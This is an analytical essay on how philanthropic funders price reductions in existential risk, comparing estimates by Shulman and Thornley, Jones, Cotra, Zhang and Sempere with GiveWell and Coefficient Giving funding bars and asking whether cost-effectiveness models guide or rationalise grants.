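In 2018, the world's 7.6 billion people had an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% per year, and supposed that spending $1 billion would reduce one year's risk by a hundredth. In his simulation, this saved about 330,000 life-years in expectation, at an average cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

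Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000, which is lower than Lewis's average of the costs in each simulated case. Both figures compare well with health spending in rich countries and badly with bed nets, as Lewis said. He thought it would be suspicious if preventing extinction were also the best way to help people alive today.

His result depends much more on the price he assumed for safety, about $100 billion per basis point of risk removed, than on his moral view. One commenter put the risk from AI at 10% over 50 years and supposed that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. Those assumptions imply a price of $100 million per basis point, or $125 per life saved, which is far better than nets even when counting only eight billion people. Another commenter thought that preventing smaller catastrophes along the way might multiply the benefit by ten.

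In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply the test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at under $400 billion and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Their only argument for the 0.1 figure is that if a thousand worlds like ours adopted the programme, it would plausibly save at least one.

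Each American's risk of death would then fall by 0.055 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the benefit comes after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if the analysis counts only them.

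Shulman and Thornley think governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of the longtermist argument, which "overshoots". If losing the future is an overwhelming loss, then almost any sacrifice by people alive today is justified for a tiny reduction in risk. But voters would not keep a government in office if it cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, for example. Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much risk as the longtermist argument would. They would add projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges, only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

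### Jones's model of AI spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of GDP Americans should spend on reducing the danger from AI. His main case gives no value to future generations. US agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones also has to assume how well spending works, since it may not remove the whole risk. In his central case, society can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He cites no evidence for either figure, but tests a wide range of values in 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the effect of a year's GDP from 0% to 99%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65.1% of them,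 and spending nothing was best in 33.1%.

The numbers in this March 2025 draft seem inconsistent. In the model's central case, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. But Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP, and this spending would remove two-thirds of that risk, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The equations appear to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If they included the cost of all ten, the first dollar in the central case would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero, both there and in most of the simulations. At a higher risk of 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the corrected model would be roughly 8% of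 GDP a year.

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk from AI, even if that risk is as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun thinks. They assume the payment would make AI completely safe, so their figure is the most that society should pay for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but that conclusion also requires knowing how much safety the money would buy.

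### Worth the cost, but not necessarily better than nets

By American standards, a programme is worth its cost if it saves a life for less than about $10 million. A programme that saves a life for $5 million meets that standard, but the same money spent on nets in Nigeria, at about $4,300 per life, would save more than 1,100 lives.

Shulman and Thornley's programme to reduce catastrophic risk costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is low enough to pass a government cost-benefit test. But a donor should count lives everywhere. Lowering the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Bed nets save nearly 19 times as many lives per dollar. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point reduction more realistic, but even then nets would save almost four times as many.

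This doesn't mean that the government should buy nets instead. It is spending its citizens' taxes, and the test is whether they would gain more from the programme than from keeping the money.

Parts of a programme can also be much more cost-effective than the whole. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Counting only present lives, this spending would be as cost-effective as nets if it produced nearly half of the 0.1-point reduction. They don't estimate its share of that reduction.

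## How do funders set a bar for the last dollar?

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still do less good than the alternatives, so funders set a *funding bar*, the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness at which they will make a grant. In principle, a funder ranks every opportunity by benefit per dollar and works down the list until the money runs out. The benefit per dollar of the last grant is the bar, because a new proposal has to displace that grant to get funded.

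Suppose a foundation is considering five grants of $10 million each, with estimated returns of 20x, 12x, 9x, 7x and 5x a common benchmark.

| Situation | Grants made | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to spend | 20x, 12x, 9x | 9x |
| $40 million to spend | 20x, 12x, 9x, 7x | 7x |
| $30 million, and staff find a new grant at 15x | 20x, 15x, 12x | 12x |
| $40 million, and the new grant at 15x | 20x, 15x, 12x, 9x | 9x |

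More money lowers the bar and better opportunities raise it. In the third row, the 9x grant loses its funding even though the grant itself has not changed. In the last row, the two changes cancel out.

In this example, a new donor who gives the foundation an extra $10 million pays for the 7x grant, which is about half as cost-effective as the average of the three grants already funded.

A foundation that works on several causes can apply the same rule across all of them. If the last grant in one cause returns 9x and the best unfunded grant in another returns 14x, the foundation does more good by moving the money. Coefficient Giving advises its donors to keep shifting money until the last dollar does about the same amount of good in every cause.

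### Giving now or later

A foundation may spend its last dollar decades from now. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra explained how Coefficient Giving, where she was a senior research analyst, thought about this. A dollar given today can't be used for the foundation's final purchase, so the foundation should fund everything it finds that is better than that purchase and invest the rest.

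For global health, one of her colleagues was building a model with two main forces. Invested money grows, while opportunities get worse as other funders take the best ones and diseases become rarer. Suppose a 10x grant is available today and investments earn 5% a year, so a dollar becomes $1.63 in ten years. If opportunities worsen by 3% a year, the equivalent grant will then return 7.4x, and by waiting the foundation will get 12x for each of today's dollars. If they worsen by 8% a year, it will get only 7.1x by waiting, so it should give now.

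Cotra thought the best giving opportunities in AI would come roughly five or ten years before transformative AI, so she did not expect a steady rate of giving to be right. Earlier work may turn out to be irrelevant, and the field may have plenty of money by the time the technology arrives.

### The bars in global health

In 2022, GiveWell required programmes to be about 10 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. The bar was 8x by late 2024, still 8x in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2025), and 6x by May 2026. Nets in Nigeria save a life for about $4,300, at 15x the benchmark. For a programme with the same mix of benefits, bars of 10x, 8x and 6x correspond to about $6,500, $8,100 and $10,800 per life saved.

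Proposals reach GiveWell throughout the year, so it can't rank them all before making any grants. According to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell sets its bar at a level where it expects to have enough money to fund everything it finds above that level. The bar therefore depends on forecasts of how much money will come in and how many good grants staff will find. Both have been rising. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, and GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025.

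GiveWell estimates that lowering its cost-effectiveness bar from 8x to 6x may add about $90 million of grants in 2026, less than a tenth of the expected total. Most of the programmes it funds are well above 8x.

These forecasts can be badly wrong. In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient Giving, but it raised $307 million. A funder that sets its bar using an overestimate like that will run short and have to turn down grants it expected to make.

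Coefficient Giving's bar for global health moved much less. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the bar fell from roughly 2,100x to roughly 2,000x, which raised the most Coefficient Giving would pay for a year of healthy life from about $48 to $50. The assets available to its largest funder, Good Ventures, had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023, but the bar fell by only 5%, partly because staff had found better things to fund in newer areas such as lead exposure and economic growth.

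Then, in July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. That is about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025 (Berger 2026). Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state", so the bars could rise again.

One reason for choosing GiveWell is that its opportunities get worse more slowly than Coefficient Giving's own as spending grows. If lowering the bar by a tenth made room for another $300 million of nets and medicine but only $20 million of policy grants, most of the new money should go to nets and medicine.

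A second reason follows from the last-dollar principle. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says potentially billions of dollars in new philanthropic capital will become available in coming years, and asks whether there will be enough concrete plans to fund. If money is plentiful later, the last dollar will buy less then, so a foundation should accept a lower return today.

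### How closely two funders agree

A single bar works only if the estimates judged against it are comparable. In 2022 and 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell tested whether theirs were by estimating the cost-effectiveness of samples of each other's grants.

| Grants being assessed | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's | About 1.1 | 1.11 |
| Coefficient Giving's | 1.27 | About 3 |

Each figure is Coefficient Giving's estimate divided by GiveWell's. On GiveWell's grants in 2025, the two funders' estimates differed by 11% on average, which is close for such rough models. But they are close partly because some differences in method cancel out. GiveWell discounts the evidence more heavily, which lowers its estimates, and counts more secondary benefits, such as higher income in later life, which raises them. Estimates for single grants can also differ by more than the average.

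GiveWell and Coefficient Giving agreed much less about Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which pay for policy work or research. Estimating the value of these grants requires guessing how likely a campaign is to succeed and how long its effects will last. A grant that Coefficient Giving puts exactly at its bar would be worth only about a third as much by GiveWell's estimates. Different researchers looked at different grants each year, so it is hard to say why the gap grew. A factor of three is still small compared with the spread in published estimates for AI safety, which differ by a factor of more than a million.

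Since 2022, Coefficient Giving had used a single factor of 1.18 to convert between the two funders' estimates. It now gives equal weight to both sets of researchers and has raised the factor to 1.6. It also places 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, and it has learned that health makes up 77% of the benefits from GiveWell's grants, not 50%. Together, these changes make GiveWell's grants look 44% better, mostly because of the new conversion factor. A GiveWell grant at 9x now counts as roughly 2,000x, compared with about 1,400x under the old conversion, which would have been well below the bar.

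The revised conversion was a more important reason for the $175 million commitment than GiveWell's disappointing fundraising. Coefficient Giving also tried to be slightly more generous than its calculations suggested, because it suspected that it favoured its own grants. GiveWell gives these comparisons less weight, because estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions".

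If the conversion still holds, GiveWell's current bar of 6x is about 1,300x in Coefficient Giving's units, or $75 per healthy year. A funder with a bar of 2,000x would not knowingly fund grants at 1,300x, so the $1 billion commitment suggests that Coefficient Giving's bar has fallen since December 2025.

### Looking for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism"

In global health, cash transfers set a minimum for the value of the last dollar. So many people are extremely poor that Coefficient Giving could have given its entire fortune to GiveDirectly without much reducing the good each dollar did. Around 2020, Cotra looked for a similar option for existential risk, a single project that could absorb billions of dollars at a steady and reasonable return.

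She chose biosecurity because laboratory science is expensive and many people already work in it. AI safety was a worse candidate at the time because the field was so small that funders struggled to find anyone to pay. The money would go towards cutting the time between discovering a new pathogen and starting to distribute a vaccine or drug from many months to a few weeks. It might pay for stockpiles of vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, or for tools that sequence a virus where it first appears.

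Cotra assumed that humanity would eventually develop this ability and that the money would bring it forward, for example from 2041 to 2040. The benefit is then a share of one year's pandemic risk. If that risk were two basis points and the faster response halved it, developing the ability a year earlier would remove one basis point of risk.

Her estimate came to roughly $200 trillion per world saved, which is $20 billion per basis point. She thought this was "quite good in some sort of cosmic sense", since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's output.

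Cotra made her $20 billion estimate to help Coefficient Giving decide how to divide its money between people alive today and the long-term future. Giving more to the long-term future would make little sense if nobody could spend it well, and she wanted to show that somebody could. She wasn't setting the price the foundation was willing to pay, as some readers thought. The estimate was deliberately conservative, because in practice the foundation would spread the money over several areas, and she thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. It didn't change how fast the foundation spent, since a shortage of suitable grantees was already limiting its spending.

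Spending at the floor of $20 billion per basis point beats today's global health programmes only for a funder who also gives weight to future people. If only the eight billion people alive today count, it comes to $25,000 per death averted, about six times the cost of averting a death with nets in Nigeria. At GiveWell's current weight for the death of a forty-year-old, that is about 1.1 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, close to the value GiveWell then gave to cash transfers.

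Cotra intended her next project to be less conservative. She wanted a best guess about AI, based on perhaps ten projects that could each absorb a tenth of the money. *AMA* (Cotra, 2021) describes her as working on how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. That estimate would be much closer to a real funding bar than the $20 billion figure.

### What a grantmaker might pay

In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much the community should pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. His answer was about $100 million to $1 billion. He was comfortable funding projects with reliable estimates of about $100 million per basis point, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $300 million. He leaned against immediately funding a project at $1 billion, but thought it deserved research and some early money because the community might become richer.

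Zhang began with a project that people had recently judged worth funding, then adjusted for his own possible bias and for the money he expected to arrive. This is sensible because a grant that funders only just accept shows roughly where their bar is. But someone still has to estimate how much risk that grant removes.

A bar of this kind can rule out an entire cause. The chance that an asteroid will end humanity this century is about 1 in 150 million. At $1 billion per basis point of risk, eliminating that chance is worth about $67,000, while finishing the search for large asteroids might cost $1.2 billion. Anyone who wants to pay for the search has to justify it by the harm from smaller asteroid impacts or accept a much higher cost per basis point.

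Zhang later called his figures off-the-cuff and worried that people would base large decisions on them. He had reason to worry, because according to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, someone compiled an unpublished list of prices for work across the effective altruism community by working backwards from his answer.

### Sempere's three thresholds

Nuño Sempere tried to derive thresholds from first principles instead of from existing grants.

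Sempere's lowest threshold comes from dividing the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. He put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%. For example, $9 billion would be just enough to remove an 18% risk at $5 million per basis point. A funder who could keep finding grants below that price would eliminate the risk with money left over. Any such grant is therefore better than the last one the funder will make, and Sempere recommends funding it enthusiastically.

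Sempere's middle threshold is the cost of technical AI safety research, taken from his model of the field. It has the same role as GiveDirectly in global health, because a funder who is offered something worse can pay for more safety research instead. Sempere notes that the threshold would have to change if another billionaire funded all the plausible research.

For the highest threshold, Sempere imagines a project that eliminates the risk of an otherwise certain catastrophe by employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each. Near the middle of those ranges, 32 million people earn $63,000 a year for 16 years, which costs about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion per basis point of risk. If a project costs more than that per basis point, even a worldwide effort at the same price could not solve the problem. Sempere treats this as a sign of gross inefficiency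 or of Pascal's mugging, though he admits that a limit on what humanity can spend doesn't strictly limit what a small donor should pay.

People often quote the three thresholds as about $5 million, $27 million and $3 billion. The first is a mean and the other two are medians.

| Threshold | Median cost per basis point | Mean cost per basis point | Cost implied by the average risk removed per dollar |
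|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | $3.5 million |
| AI safety research | $27 million | $94 billion | $7.4 million |
| Maximum | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | $1.5 billion |

The choice matters most for AI safety research. Its mean cost is about 14 times the mean for the maximum threshold, so a reader who compared means would conclude that the research fails even the weakest test. The last column is the relevant one for expected risk reduction, and there the research costs only about twice the minimum threshold.

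Cotra's $20 billion is also above Sempere's maximum in every column. Under his rule, a funder would reject the project she chose as a reasonable way to spend billions.

### Three different questions

These numbers seem to conflict partly because they are answers to different questions. The table gives an answer to each. The first two rows include only the eight billion people alive today, with an average of 40 years of life left.

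| Question | How to answer it | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| What is survival worth? | Multiply the life-years saved by $50,000 to $100,000 | $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion |
| What would beat global health? | Multiply the deaths averted by the $4,300 that nets cost per life | $3.4 billion |
| What does the best available grant cost? | Compare actual projects, or divide the money by the risk | About $5 million to $1 billion |

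Sempere uses a pair of headphones to explain the difference between what something is worth and what a funder should pay for it. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him because they improved his mood and his work, but he had no reason to pay that much when he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, removing a basis point of risk may be worth trillions of dollars, but a funder has no reason to pay trillions, or even billions, if someone offers to do it for $100 million. Sempere suspects that confusion about this has led people to overvalue longtermist projects.

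Funders' bars can differ widely. Shulman and Thornley's programme for the US government passes a cost-benefit test but is less cost-effective than bed nets. It costs $40 billion for each basis point reduction in catastrophic risk, so no funder with a bar like Zhang's would consider it.

A funder choosing between AI safety and global health needs the second question, while one who has already set money aside for existential risk needs the third. Using the wrong one is expensive. Suppose the best research costs $27 million per basis point of existential risk removed and can absorb $1 billion at that price. A funder who instead spends $1 billion on a project because it is more cost-effective than bednets might remove only one basis point, when the same money could have removed 37.

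The third question isn't enough by itself either. A funder who looks only at existential risk will make the best grant available, even if it costs $100 billion per basis point of risk reduced. If the funder counts only present people, a comparison with global health would show that bed nets do far more good.

### New money for AI safety

Coefficient Giving's 2,000x bar applies to global health and wellbeing. The funder does not appear to have published an equivalent price per basis point for its AI grants, even though it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI and biosecurity in 2026. It says it is increasing this funding because transformative AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready for it.

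The thirteen funders on Manifund's list expected to spend more than three times as much on AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. Many people in philanthropy expect a further windfall when AI companies go public, since staff who own shares would have more to give. How far this should lower the bar depends on how quickly the returns to safety work diminish. Suppose each doubling of the field's total spending removes 7% of the remaining risk, and that risk is now 10%. Going from $3 billion to $6 billion removes 70 basis points of risk, at about $43 million per basis point. Going from $6 billion to $12 billion removes another 65, at about $92 million per basis point. A funder with a bar of $50 million per basis point should fund the first doubling but not all of the second, so if funding keeps growing, the funder will have to accept a higher cost per basis point.

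New money also attracts new researchers and organisations, which helps keep the bar from falling. In 2021, Cotra said the main obstacle was finding people to fund. If the field now has many more good applicants, a foundation could spend several times as much without making much weaker grants.

Timing may matter more than either of these. If transformative AI arrives around 2032, Cotra's window of five to ten years beforehand runs from 2022 to 2027. Money that a foundation saves for the 2040s would do little to make AI safer. Funders would have to spend their last dollar for AI safety within a few years, so one who still has a large fortune should accept weaker grants now than one who expects to make grants for another 30 years.

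## Do models guide longtermist grants or justify them afterwards?

A model guides a grant decision if the funder made it before deciding and a different result would have changed the grant. A model that fails this test may still explain the grant or help the funder learn from it, but other reasons determined where the money went.

GiveWell's estimate for deworming in India could not have guided the grants, because GiveWell made them years before it modelled them. Even a model built before a grant can have no effect on the decision. Suppose a funder values each basis point reduction in extinction risk at $1 trillion and is considering a $1 million grant. The grant passes if it reduces the risk by at least a millionth of a basis point. A funder who likes the proposal is unlikely to guess a lower number, so the calculation is very unlikely to change the decision.

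Outsiders can seldom apply the test with confidence, because funders usually publish the grants they made, not the proposals they rejected or the early drafts of their models. But outsiders can check how far an estimate is from the funder's bar and read what funders say about how they decide.

### The lead scanner, input by input

Coefficient Giving's grant for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint is speculative, but the funder modelled it in detail. Its *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) gives the inputs. The grant would pay for testing 200 to 300 painted samples with both the scanner and laboratory methods, and for working with a national government to put the scanner to use.

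The model multiplies the share of lead exposure in poorer countries that comes from paint (5%) by the share of the problem in countries that would adopt the scanner (20%), which gives 1% of all lead exposure. It then assumes that the scanner would cut lead paint in those countries by 32% and has a 50% chance of becoming an accepted method. Multiplying the 1% by both figures gives the 0.16% cut in the global burden of lead.

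Coefficient Giving values the whole burden at about $2.3 trillion a year in its welfare units, so the cut is worth about $3.7 billion a year. It gives development of the scanner 10% of the credit, takes 80% of that share for itself, and assumes that the grant brings the scanner forward by eight years. The resulting benefit is $2.3 billion for $350,000, or about 6,500x. Without rounding, the inputs give nearly 6,700x.

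The last column of the table shows the result if one input takes the worst value in its range and the others stay the same.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Result at the worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead exposure that comes from paint | 5% | 5% to 20% | 6,700x |
| Chance that the scanner becomes an accepted method | 50% | 40% to 75% | 5,300x |
| Share of the problem in countries that adopt it | 20% | 10% to 40% | 3,300x |
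| Formal producers' share of the lead paint market | 60% | 40% to 80% | 5,400x |
| Cut in lead paint from formal producers | 20% | 10% to 30% | 5,400x |
| Cut in lead paint from informal producers | 50% | 25% to 90% | 4,600x |
| Credit due to development of the scanner | 10% | 5% to 20% | 3,300x |
| Years by which the grant speeds up development | 8 | None given | |
| Coefficient Giving's share of the credit for development | 80% | None given | |

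Coefficient Giving points out that no single pessimistic input takes the result below its bar of about 2,000x, but two together can. If the scanner is adopted only by countries that account for 10% of the problem, and only 5% of the credit goes to its development, the result is about 1,700x. With every input at its worst value, the result is about 540x.

The eight-year speed-up matters as much as any other input, but it has no published range. The grant would fall below the bar if the true speed-up were less than about two and a half years. According to *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025), Coefficient Giving usually assumes five years, which would lower the result to about 4,200x.

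The scanner model does fairly well on the test because some plausible combinations of inputs would have led to a rejection, and Coefficient Giving usually doesn't fund anything below its bar. Readers have to rely on Hickman's account of the timing, which is that staff often make these calculations while deciding.

It is easier to see how a model could affect a decision when the estimate is close to the funding bar. Coefficient Giving assessed an organisation that had spent about $300,000 to raise about $800,000 for GiveWell's top charities. In a survey of the organisation's donors, 15% of the money came from people who already knew about effective giving, so staff deducted 15% and estimated that each dollar spent raises $2.27, above the $2 bar for such grants. If the survey had led staff to deduct more than 25%, the estimate would have fallen below the bar.

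Hickman adds that staff record predictions about their grants and check them later. In a review of about 1,000 predictions, events that staff had given a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. This is good evidence that staff do not deceive themselves much about outcomes they can observe.

All of these examples come from global health and wellbeing, where Coefficient Giving says its methods are most developed. It also says it may skip a full analysis for grants that are very small or hard to model. This is sensible, since a bad model can be worse than none. But it means a funder can apply a strict rule to grants it knows how to model and no such rule to the most speculative ones.

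### How funders choose AI grants

The fullest public account of how a large funder chooses longtermist grants dates from a shortage of money. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paused most new longtermist commitments. Funders connected to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had just collapsed, had stopped giving, and shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. In early 2023, Karnofsky explained in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how staff had set a higher bar:

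1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some by the FTX funders. If Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose ranked higher. Karnofsky merged the lists and mostly deferred to the team leaders.
2. Staff worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return on investments, they could spend about 8% of the starting capital a year over 20 years, or 5.5% over 50.
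3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and looked at what funding each tier would cost. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have met the new standard outright, and about 70% would have met it with the fifth tier included. So the exercise had consequences, since at least 30% of that spending would not have qualified under the new standard.

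The ranking drew on rough estimates of impact and on grantmakers' intuitions, and Karnofsky said the choice of cut-off involved "a heavy dose of intuition". He thought the ideal method would be to estimate each grant's value per dollar, perhaps by how much it lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced a recommendation that he believed or understood well enough to override his less formal judgment. He didn't consider the formal approach hopeless, but thought doing it well would take far more time than anyone had spent, and that staff had better uses for that time.

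By Karnofsky's account, the largest longtermist funder had formal models of value per dollar in early 2023, but their results didn't change what he would do. The rougher estimates used in the ranking may have moved some grants from one tier to another, but nobody outside the funder can tell which ones.

Several readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers, and some grantees said it could publish theirs. Others replied that people would read the list as a ranking of organisations instead of grants, and that staff had compiled it too quickly for small differences to mean much. These are fair reasons to keep the list private, but doing so leaves critics with nothing to check.

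The sums are much larger now. In a May 2026 job advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's AI team expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The team responds to proposals, renews and expands successful grants, and increasingly looks for gaps in the field and recruits founders to fill them. The advertisement mentions an "ROI bar", or minimum return on investment, but does not explain how staff estimate the return on an AI grant.

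In a comment, the blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether grantmaking needs so much expertise. He has sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety. He said that its temporary grantmakers investigate for a month or two, then move millions of dollars using "common-sense models", for example that an organisation seems good and needs money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

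A member of the AI team replied that an organisation can do good work and still be short of money because it wants a wider range of donors, its next project falls below the bar, or staff haven't had time to look at it again. Neither gave an estimate for any of the five organisations, so a reader can't tell whether they disagreed about the value of the work, the level of the bar, or only how much time an investigation takes.

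Smaller funders seem to work informally too. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* says that evaluators of longtermist grants mostly rely on expert intuition, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, spends around an hour on each. The fund has published reasons for its decisions, and those in its *August 2019* (2019) vary in length, partly because some members had more time than others to write them. These explanations help readers understand a grant, but they don't show what would have persuaded the fund to reject it.

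Funders also use evidence other than models. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna said that when a grant is risky, Coefficient Giving looks for a credible account of how the work would succeed. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn–Lugar programme as the kind of story that inspires and informs its AI grants. Through that programme, the United States helped to remove and secure nuclear weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. A famous success shows that policy work can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how often such work succeeds, because few people retell the failures.

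EA Funds, which launched a fund for transformative AI in 2026, takes applications from anyone because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have thought to ask for. Staff cannot model such projects in advance, but they could model them once the applications arrive.

### Do researchers agree on what grants are worth?

If funders rely on judgment, it matters how consistent that judgment is. Nuño Sempere ran two small experiments to find out.

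In the first, six researchers compared 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. An app showed each researcher two pieces at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports that the researchers mostly agreed on how to rank the pieces but not on the size of the differences. One thought the best piece was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst (5.1 factors of ten), and another thought it was about 4 trillion times as valuable (12.6 factors of ten). The average was 7.6 factors of ten.

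The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin made three comparisons that together implied one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Gavin Leech, who was trying hard to be consistent, valued one piece at 10 times another by one route and 50,000 times by a second.

They had each spent only an hour or two, and some were unsure what "value" meant, so more time and clearer instructions would probably have helped. Still, Sempere expected this group to influence several million dollars of grants, and he guessed that funders' preferences were just as inconsistent.

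For the second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) again recruited six researchers, this time with some knowledge of AI safety. They assessed Open Philanthropy's nine 2018 grants of more than $10,000 for reducing risks from AI, judging how much good each had done compared with what would have happened without it.

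Most of the researchers first estimated the grants' values in two ways. They compared pairs of grants in the app. Then they compared each grant with a reference grant, and used that comparison to value the grant relative to a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. Each estimate was a range that the researcher was 90% sure contained the true value. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, which greatly surprised Sempere.

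The group then talked for an hour and made new estimates, which mostly agreed. For the grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, for example, all six final ranges overlapped, though one ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from 48 to 90. One of the six included negative values, so the researcher who gave it thought the grant might have done harm.

The agreement could mean that the researchers had learned from each other or given in to social pressure. Sempere took the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy. A better check would be to ask a separate group to assess the same grants without seeing the first group's answers.

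Even these rough judgments could have changed how Open Philanthropy spent its money if they had come before the grants. Before the discussion, one researcher attributed 71% of the nine grants' total value to the Oxford grant, which cost $429,770, at most 11% of the money. If that researcher was right, each dollar spent on it did about 20 times as much good as the average dollar spent on the other eight. But the experiment came four years after the grants, so it could only inform later decisions, such as whether to renew them.

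The exercise also took fairly little time. Sempere estimates 20 to 40 hours in total, or roughly three to five hours per grant. He guessed that the effective altruism community made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and estimated that evaluating all of them at that rate would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff.

### Reasons to think that models rationalise

Motivated reasoning is looking for arguments that support what you already want to believe. Linch Zhang, whose price for a basis point of risk has been widely quoted, wrote an essay called "The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism". He took part in Sempere's first experiment, where the essay was one of the 15 pieces being rated. He rated it lower than most of the other participants did, but rated another of his own pieces higher than they did.

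Models of speculative grants are vulnerable to motivated reasoning because analysts can choose many of the inputs freely. An analyst who likes a project and raises each of five inputs by 60% will increase the result about tenfold without making any single input look unreasonable. A funder who then picks the highest estimates will also be subject to the optimizer's curse.

Coefficient Giving's model of a tuberculosis trial shows how much one free input can affect an estimate. The grant paid for a trial of adding atorvastatin, a cheap heart drug, to the usual treatment. The original estimate of about 3,000x assumed that there was a 40% chance of success and that the grant would bring the new treatment forward by one year. More than a year after making the grant, Coefficient Giving wrote that it should have used a chance of success closer to 30% and allowed 18 years instead of eight for the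 drug to come into wide use.

If tuberculosis cases keep falling by 2% a year, as in the model, those two corrections lower the result to about 1,900x, just under the bar. But Coefficient Giving also decided that the speed-up should have been closer to three years than one, which raises the result to about 5,700x. Its reasons are plausible, since few other funders were available and it had supported the lead researcher at an early stage. But no one can observe when the treatment would have arrived without the grant, so a reader can't tell whether this change was an honest correction or was made to raise the result.

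The way analysts use a model can add to the problem. In another version of its article, Coefficient Giving says that a key purpose of these calculations is to work out "what would have to be true" for a grant to meet the bar. This is a good way to find the assumptions that most need checking, but someone justifying a grant they had already chosen would also start with the answer and look for inputs that produce it. The calculation guides the decision only if the analyst checks those inputs and would drop the grant if they were wrong.

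Later results may show whether a model of a health grant was right, but they rarely correct models of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's fund for effective giving and careers can also compare its forecasts with the money charities received. In its plans for 2026, it reports that ten organisations it funded moved about $14 million in 2025, an average return of about five to one after adjustments. Even so, it wonders whether the fund is "being drawn too much toward what's easier to evaluate".

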